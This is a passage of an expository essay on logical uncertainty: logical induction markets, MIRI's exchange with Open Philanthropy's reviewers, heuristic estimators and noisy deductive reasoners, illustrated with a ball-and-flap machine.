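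For example, if the large trader buys 0.7 − x shares of TOPₙ when the price is x, it buys 0.3 shares at a price of 0.4 and sells 0.2 at a price of 0.9. The adjustment turns x into x + (0.7 − x) = 0.7, so the price settles at 0.7, where the trader neither buys nor sells. If the trader always buys one share, the price goes to 1.

Without the continuity requirement, there might be no suitable price. Gödel's methods give a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. If a trader bought it at every price below 0.5 and sold it at every other price, no price would stop the trading. A continuous trader who buys at some prices and sells at others must make no trade at some price in between.

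The deductive process gives the algorithm only bare logical facts. If we number the basic sentences, the algorithm receives messages such as "either sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true". It has no other information about machines or balls.

### What follows for the machines

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many theorems from the criterion. Some concern the price of a single sentence over many days. For example, the price of TOP₅ must converge. If it kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price, earning 20 cents each time while never holding more than one share.

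The limiting prices are also coherent. The price of TOP₅ tends to 1 if machine 5 sends its ball to the top, and to 0 otherwise. If a theorem's price tended to 0.9 instead, a trader could wait until the deductive process had released the theorem and the price had nearly settled, then gain about 10 cents a day.

PA may be unable to prove that the ball never comes out of a machine with unlimited memory. In that case, the price of the sentence "the ball reaches the top chute" has a limit strictly between 0 and 1. To see why the price can't tend to 0, suppose a trader buys one share when it falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The trader never spends more than $1 in all, but would collect an unlimited number of shares if the price tended to 0. Some plausible assignment always makes the sentence true, so those shares could be worth any amount. A logical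 inductor therefore remains permanently uncertain about such machines, which is the option that Sawin and Demski's theorem left open. As Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot also satisfy the Gaifman condition.

Other theorems concern the price of TOPₙ on day n, long before PA settles it. If every machine in the row sends its ball to the top, that price tends to 1. The same holds for any quick sequence of theorems, even if PA has no single proof that covers them all. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. Pairing the nth sentence with day n is a fairly arbitrary choice. A program can also write the sequence TOP₁, TOP₄, TOP₉ and so on quickly, so the price of TOPₙ² on day n tends to 1 too.

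The prices also come to fit relations between sentences whose truth is not yet settled in the market. If PA proves that exactly three machines in each group of seven send the ball to the top, the sum of the seven prices tends to 3, even if nobody can tell which three machines do so. Such results show that every logical inductor is inductively coherent.

If the outcomes look random, the price tends to their frequency. This randomness condition resembles the Benford test's, except that the programs that select machines may also use the market's prices. For example, if in the long run 70 percent of the machines in every such selection send the ball to the top, the price of TOPₙ on day n tends to 0.7.

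| Outcomes of the machines | Price of TOPₙ on day n | Price of one fixed TOPₖ after many days |
|---|---|---|
| Always "top" | tends to 1 | tends to 1 |
| "Top" for even n, "bottom" for odd n | tends to 1 for even n and 0 for odd n | tends to 1 for even k and 0 for odd k |
| "Top" for 70 percent, with no pattern that helps | tends to 0.7 | tends to 1 or 0, depending on what machine k does |

The problem is harder if the machines come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the machines in a batch do the same thing. Even if each batch is like the toss of a fair coin, the running frequency never settles. After a batch of 1,000 "top" machines, at least 90 percent of all machines so far have sent the ball to the top. If the next 10,000 all send it to the bottom, the figure falls to 10 percent or less. A stronger version of the theorem covers this case by considering only selections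 that add few more machines until earlier outcomes are known. If the share of "top" machines tends to 50 percent in every such selection, the day-n price tends to 0.5. On a particular day, the prices could still look badly wrong compared with the outcomes so far.

### Time, waiting and single machines

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To choose the day's prices, it checks every combination of truth values for the sentences that the large trader buys or sells, and repeats this for each set of prices it tries. Limiting the traders to strategies that take at most about n² steps would make the market faster to compute, but the market would miss patterns that take longer to find. The algorithm also has no way to direct its computation to the sentences that matter for a decision, so it does not meet Savage's request for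 a theory that allows for the effort of thinking.

We also can't calculate how long to wait for good prices. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and name a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem of PA by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day and a margin at which the price is lower than the program's answer allows. If the sentence is a theorem, we eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price tends to a limit below 1, so we eventually find such a day. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems, so no program can name these days. Similarly, the theorems guarantee that the price of TOPₙ on day n approaches 0.7, but they don't show when it will be close.

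A further theorem implies that the logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about prices on any particular day. If we take a logical inductor and change its prices in any way on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23, and we could do the same for the first billion days. A trader can profit from this, but only by a finite amount, and the criterion forbids only unlimited gains.

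The reasoner with the sixty-gate machine has one box and needs a probability by this evening. The criterion allows any probability for the box's TOP tonight, including 0.001. The algorithm does produce a definite probability, but early on it depends heavily on the arbitrary order in which the algorithm lists the traders. The probability must tend to 1 in the long run, because the ball does come out at the top, but nothing guarantees that it will be close to 1 by this evening.

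## How closely does the formalism match realistic agents?

Soares and Fallenstein left open how well the formalism captures what a realistic agent does, and they never claimed that real reasoners keep a list of sentences with a probability for each. Their companion report adds that the theory will eventually have to move beyond logical sentences. The man with the plans of the box, for example, would probably imagine a ball rolling past the first few levers, compare the mechanism with others he has known, and stop when he ran out of time.

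### Why study sentences at all?

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker considering whether to fund MIRI, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess some of MIRI's recent papers. Four were the grantmaker's technical advisers and eight came from outside. Soares (2016) answered the reviews point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*.

One adviser wrote that MIRI expected reliable reasoners to resemble systems that prove theorems. Soares replied that such reasoners need not resemble theorem-provers any more than people do, and that advanced AI "will almost certainly not be logic-based". But he expected any general reasoner to face problems it can't settle by deduction in the time it has. A theory of probability for that situation would make it easier to design systems whose reasoning people can understand.

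Soares chose sentences largely for convenience, because logicians already have a large body of theory for writing and manipulating them. To study uncertainty about what programs do, one can write claims about programs in a formal language and look for a good way to assign them probabilities. Soares called this the simplest formal setting for toy models of limited deduction, and said MIRI would gladly use better tools if they appeared.

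Another adviser thought that real agents would rely on heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work) and use logic only where it helps. Soares answered that if a heuristic approximates a method that wouldn't work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. He also pointed out that the self-referential arguments behind many impossibility results are not specific to logic. An earlier example of self-reference was the sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. Any program that answers questions about its own output faces the same difficulty, whether it uses proof or guesswork.

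This is a good reason to take the impossibility results seriously, but a weaker reason to expect a theory of probabilities on sentences to explain successful heuristics, since many of those heuristics were not designed to approximate any stated ideal.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) include six reviews of two papers on logical uncertainty, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. The second paper deals with forecasting a series of computations whose results arrive later and later.

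The outside reviewers were mostly unimpressed. One, who also worked on decisions under computational limits, liked the general area but thought *Inductive Coherence* was little help to someone who has to make a decision. Its algorithm takes double-exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is already about 18 billion billion for n = 6. Someone who stops it early has no assurance that the estimate is near its limit, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no program could determine how near it is. The reviewer also saw no obvious way to include a person's existing beliefs.

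A second outside reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier ones don't. Soares agreed that the lack of such examples was a weakness. The reviewer also objected that algorithms that go through all proofs take exponential time, and that the search would probably grow too large before it gave any reasonable probabilities. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He said the best-known ideal methods of learning can't be computed at all and still don't cover mathematical conjectures or the outputs of programs, so he considered a method that takes double-exponential time progress because it is at least computable.

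One adviser called probabilities for logical statements "a nice simplified setting" but doubted that *Inductive Coherence* said much about whether a system is safe to use. A system that misses a pattern may do no harm if it is suitably unsure. But an inductively coherent program may be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computation.

The most pointed criticism came from an outside reviewer of the paper on delayed results, who found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to allow unlimited computing power when the original question arises from a lack of it. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The best-known ideal methods of learning can't be computed, and they still don't cover mathematical conjectures or the outputs of programs. Compared with those, a method that takes double-exponential time is progress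 because it is at least computable.

Soares did not find either paper compelling by itself, but he was interested that the simple methods for respecting logical relations did not fit together with the simple methods for learning frequencies. The reviewers wrote before the publication of *Logical Induction*, which combined the two abilities but is open to the same objections about running time and early estimates.

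### Guesses, quantities and unfinished simulations

People who do mathematics spend much of their time on things other than proofs. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) begins with George Pólya's observation that one has to guess a theorem before proving it, and guess the idea of the proof before working out the details, combining observations and following analogies along the way. Huang asks where the information in this guesswork is, if it isn't in the proofs.

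His answer uses descriptions of possible worlds. Take a language whose only property is "is red". At the first level, a description states whether anything is red and whether anything isn't, which gives four descriptions. At the second level, it also states what else exists besides each kind of thing. Each sentence is equivalent to a list of descriptions at some level, and its plausibility can be divided among them. In a richer language some descriptions are contradictory, and no program can always tell which ones, so a limited reasoner has to give some plausibility to contradictory descriptions.

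The number of descriptions rises from 4 at the first level to 256 at the second and 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) at the third, which is too many for any agent to store a separate probability for each. A defender of the formalism can answer that a program could compute probabilities on request instead of storing them. The language is also broad enough to express numerical questions and abstractions such as "the gates act as a counter".

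One of Open Philanthropy's advisers suggested studying AlphaGo, which does something similar without sentences. The program plays the board game Go and estimates the chance of winning from each position. These estimates should be related in a way that resembles coherence, since a position is winning if the player can move from it to another winning position.

We can do the same with the flap machine. Each configuration leads to exactly one next configuration, so a configuration and its successor should have the same estimated chance of "top". A program could first simulate configurations close to the end of the run, such as those that need fewer than a hundred drops. It would find that the ball leaves at the top when the first gate and the outlet flap match (0 with "bottom", or 1 with "top"), and at the bottom otherwise. The sixty-gate machine starts with its first gate at 0 and its flap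 at "bottom", so the program would predict "top" with some confidence.

This prediction combines a partial simulation with an analogy, and most people would consider it reasonable. The step that still needs support is that the pattern also holds for configurations far from the exit, and the formalism can express this. But most of the work was in noticing that those two of the machine's sixty-one parts mattered.

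### Choosing what to compute

A reasoner with limited time has to decide which calculation to do first. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied such decisions around 1990, calling the subject metareasoning. They treated a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the choice that follows, minus the loss from the time it takes. Open Philanthropy's outside reviewer traced computer scientists' work on such problems to Russell and Eric Horvitz.

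Suppose someone offers our reasoner a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if the sixty-gate machine's TOP is true. She gives TOP a probability of 0.5, so if she has to answer at once, she declines. She could also do some thinking first:

| What she does before answering | Cost of her time | Effect on her probability | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | Stays at 0.5 | $0 |
| Simulates 1,000 drops | $1 | Stays at 0.5 | −$1 |
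| Looks for a pattern for an hour | $5 | 0.3 chance of settling TOP | $1 |

If she settles the question, there is an even chance that TOP is true, in which case she would buy the ticket and gain $40. The hour is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.5 × $40 = $6 before she subtracts its cost. The simulation is cheaper and more likely to finish, but it can't change what she does.

The formalism can supply the 0.3, which is a logical probability, but not the dollar figures. Soares goes further and describes the whole problem of AI as one of logical uncertainty. On this view, some function takes an agent's next action and returns how good the universe would be if the agent took it, and the agent has to find an action with a high value. Deciding what to compute would be one case of this problem.

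Filling in the table also takes time that she could have spent on the machine. Russell and Wefald kept the calculation manageable by assuming that the reasoner considers one computation at a time and acts immediately after it. Under this assumption, she can overlook computations that are useful only in combination. She can predict the chute if she learns both that the lift runs an odd number of times and that the flap flips at every lift. She can't predict it from either fact alone, so each discovery looks worthless when considered separately.

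### One machine, this evening

Most of the theorems about logical induction concern long-run behavior, and none of them guarantees that a particular machine will assign a good probability at a particular time. Open Philanthropy's adviser considered this the bigger problem with such work. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and expected more from research on known faults in working systems. One example was a popular learning algorithm that systematically overestimates how good its situation is, a fault that a later version corrects.

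Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but thought that existing research groups were well placed to do it. Soares and Fallenstein defend the more abstract approach with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no move follows necessarily from a position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that examines the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can build that tree, but the ideal player shows what a practical chess program tries to approximate.

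The comparison with Shannon's game tree for chess is fair up to a point. The full tree gives each position a definite value of win, loss or draw. Similarly, the ideal value for a sentence that PA can settle is its truth value, which takes no new theory to state. The reasoner still lacks a standard for the probability she should assign after an hour's work, and the full tree doesn't provide one for chess either. The logical induction criterion sets a standard for an infinite sequence of estimates, but any single estimate is compatible with it.

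She could instead test herself on machines whose outcomes she can check. She would spend an hour on each, write down her probabilities, and then see whether the ball came out at the top in about 90 of the 100 cases she gave 0.9. If so, she has some reason to trust a probability of 0.9 that she gives for a new machine, even without a theorem about the long run.

However, she can only check machines that finish within an hour. At one gate passage per second, a flap machine with ten gates takes 34 minutes and one with eleven takes 68, so she can check machines with at most ten gates. Suppose the workshop that makes these machines sets the outlet flap to start at "bottom" on every machine with up to ten gates and at "top" on every larger one. All the machines she checks will send the ball to the top, and all the larger ones will send it to the bottom. If she hasn't noticed that the flap's starting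 position matters, she will be confident and wrong about every larger machine.

Another adviser found the same weakness in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. Its theorem assumes that one of the available forecasters always makes the best possible predictions. The adviser wrote that this in effect assumes that whatever predicts short computations well also predicts long ones well, which is a large part of what one would like to show.

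### The plans and the physical machine

TOP describes the machine as it appears in the plans. Someone who bets on the real ball also has to consider whether the plans are right, and even tiny faults matter when the machine runs for a long time.

Suppose a gate sticks on average once in a billion passages. When it sticks, the ball still goes where the gate's position sends it, but the gate fails to flip. If the first gate sticks before the final drop, the number of lifts changes by one, so the flap ends up on the other side. If any other gate sticks, the number of lifts changes by an even number, and the ball leaves by the same chute. The outcome therefore depends on whether the first gate sticks an even or an odd number of times. If λ is the expected number of times it sticks, the chance of an even number is (1 + e^(−2λ)) / 2.

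| Gates | Expected number of times the first gate sticks | Probability of TOP after a proof | Chance that the real ball leaves at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.000001 | 1 | 0.999999 |
| 30 | 1.07 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 60 | about 1.15 billion | 1 | 0.50 |

The short proof is nearly as good as anyone could want when there are ten gates, but with sixty gates it predicts no better than a person who has never seen the plans and says 0.5.

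The formalism can accommodate faults that someone has thought of. For every pattern of stuck gates, there is a sentence that states where the ball would go, and ordinary probability can weight these sentences by how likely each pattern is. Soares suggests a more general reply, which treats uncertainty about the physical world as logical uncertainty about what the laws of physics imply, combined with uncertainty about where in the universe one is. In principle, a sticking gate is then another consequence of those laws. But nobody has an atom-level plan of the box, so this doesn't help the person who has to bet.

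Faults that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation limited to the features that seemed relevant would not have found this design. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that testing is not enough and that designers need to understand formally why a system works. The example also counts against relying on proofs alone, because a proof about the circuit diagram would have missed the radio too.

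One of Open Philanthropy's advisers described how better theory might help. If a reasoner considers a very broad family of models, such as all programs up to some large size, the true one may be among them. If it is, she has two remaining problems: she doesn't know which model is right, and she makes errors because she can't compute what each one predicts. A theory of logical uncertainty would help with the second problem. But the adviser doubted that a broad family always contains the true model, and preferred to assume that the model will be wrong somewhere and build systems that can tolerate it. That approach seems more useful for a machine with thirty sticky gates.

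### Estimating quantities directly

Some researchers still aim to study reasoning under limited deduction but no longer assign numbers to sentences. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, proposes studying heuristic estimators, which are programs that take a precisely defined mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess of its value. The arguments need not be proofs. Each may simply point out a feature of the problem that the estimate should take into account.

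The guiding principle is to treat two parts of a problem as independent until an argument shows that they are connected. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way, and the coin-toss estimate for Antihydra is an example. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions that Terence Tao used the same principle to explain why the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about sums of whole numbers, is plausible. Such estimates come from the structure of the problem rather than from experiments on random cases.

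For the flap machine with sixty gates, the estimator could begin by estimating the number of drops. The ball leaves when every gate is at 1. With no further information, the estimator treats the gates as sixty independent coin tosses at each drop, so the chance of leaving on any one drop is 2⁻⁶⁰. The expected number of drops is then 2⁶⁰, which happens to be exactly right even though the gates are not random.

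The estimator would do less well on the chute. If it treats the outlet flap as independent of the gates, it gives "top" a probability of 1/2. Suppose someone then gives it an argument that the first gate and the flap start in matching positions and flip together at every lift. This single connection implies that the flap is at "top" whenever all the gates are at 1, so the estimate rises to 1.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu list properties that a good estimator should have and report that no existing candidate satisfies them all. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives two examples: estimates of sums should add up, and the estimator should respect proofs. It then proposes another property, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors easily. If the estimator could predict that its estimates for machines with an even number of gates are too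 high on average, it should already have lowered them. The idea comes from a law of ordinary probability that a person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold after learning more.

The main open problem in the 2022 paper is whether any estimator can accept the good arguments without also accepting misleading ones. This closely resembles the problem of the presenter who moved the probability of TOP by choosing which true theorems to show. Switching from sentences to quantities does not remove the problem, because somebody still has to choose the arguments. The paper proposes starting with Boolean circuits, networks of simple parts that each compute "and", "or" or "not", where one can define the quantities precisely and study small cases.

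Heuristic estimators suit someone who wants an estimate soon, since they return one however few arguments they are given. They also match the way people use partial explanations. But like the formalism that assigns probabilities to sentences, they don't determine which arguments are worth looking for.

### As good as any quick program

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel include the limit on computation in their definition of a good estimate. They consider problems of increasing size, with a probability distribution that specifies how often each problem comes up. An estimator must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has an average squared error smaller by more than a margin that shrinks toward zero as the problems grow.

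Suppose a workshop wires n gates together at random, and 70 percent of its machines send the ball to the top. If no quick program can predict better than by using that frequency, the optimal estimate is about 0.7 for every machine, with an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. But if Fan and Kim's algorithm for ARRIVAL is correct, a quick program can compute exactly where the ball goes in any machine that has only ARRIVAL's switches and always releases its ball. Optimal estimates for such machines would then have to be close to 0 or 1 for nearly all large ones, instead of always 0.7. For machines with more complicated parts, 0.7 might still be the best quick estimate.

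One could use the same approach for sentences of PA. Whether TOP has a proof of at most a million lines is a bounded question, and a quick program can estimate the probability that the answer is yes. If the program gives 0.06 for a proof of TOP and 0.02 for a proof of "not TOP" within the same limit, one could assign TOP a probability of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75.

This standard meets the objection that a theory of limited reasoners should account for computing limits. But its guarantee is an average over many machines and becomes exact only as they grow, so it doesn't cover any particular machine. The guarantee also depends on the distribution of machines, so an estimator that was optimal may do badly if the workshop changes how it wires them.

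### Reasoners who make mistakes

All the reasoners so far deduce without error but run out of time. Wolpert and Kinney (2020), in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, start from the fact that real mathematicians also make mistakes. They quote Henri Poincaré, who called himself "absolutely incapable of adding without mistakes", and argue that any physical reasoner, however advanced, has some chance of error at each step.

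The model is a Turing machine whose steps are partly random. It keeps a list of open questions and a list of accepted claims. In each round it adds new questions, tries to answer some, and moves the answered ones to the list of claims. It may also occasionally withdraw an old claim. Each answer classifies a string of symbols in one of four ways: provable, refutable, undecidable, or not a proper formula. The machine runs forever, and the probability of an answer is the chance that the machine gives it in the long run. The model therefore describes what a community of mathematicians might conclude if it worked indefinitely.

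To add noise to the ball machine example, suppose a person traces the ball by hand and, on average once in a thousand drops, makes a slip that reverses the predicted chute. With five gates, she has to trace 32 drops, and her answer is right with probability (1 + 0.998³²) / 2, or about 0.97. With ten gates, she has to trace 1,024 drops, and the probability falls to about 0.56. If the short argument about the counter takes five steps, each with the same chance of a slip, all five are correct with probability 0.995, however many gates there are.

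The model also explains why people trust a result more when several lines of reasoning support it. If two people trace the five-gate machine independently, start from even odds and both arrive at "top", the probability that they are right is

0.97² / (0.97² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.999.

Wolpert and Kinney prove a more general version, in which each further line of reasoning raises the probability of a claim as long as that reasoning is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. They also justify mathematicians' common habit of treating a known theorem as evidence for a conjecture that would make the theorem more likely.

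Wolpert and Kinney suggest that noise may even remove logical omniscience. If each step of a proof may fail, long proofs become unreliable, and a reasoner may know only finitely many theorems with more than a given probability, such as 0.9. They offer this as a direction for research and do not prove it.

The suggestion would explain why a reasoner can't be sure of theorems whose proofs are all long, but the box was meant to illustrate a different doubt. For simplicity, Wolpert and Kinney assume that mathematicians' present beliefs match the answers the community will eventually give. A probability of 0.9 for TOP then means that the community would settle on a different answer in one history out of ten. The man with the plans of the box may be certain that a careful community would get the answer right. He gives TOP a probability of 0.9 because it is evening and he has traced only part of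 the ball's path.
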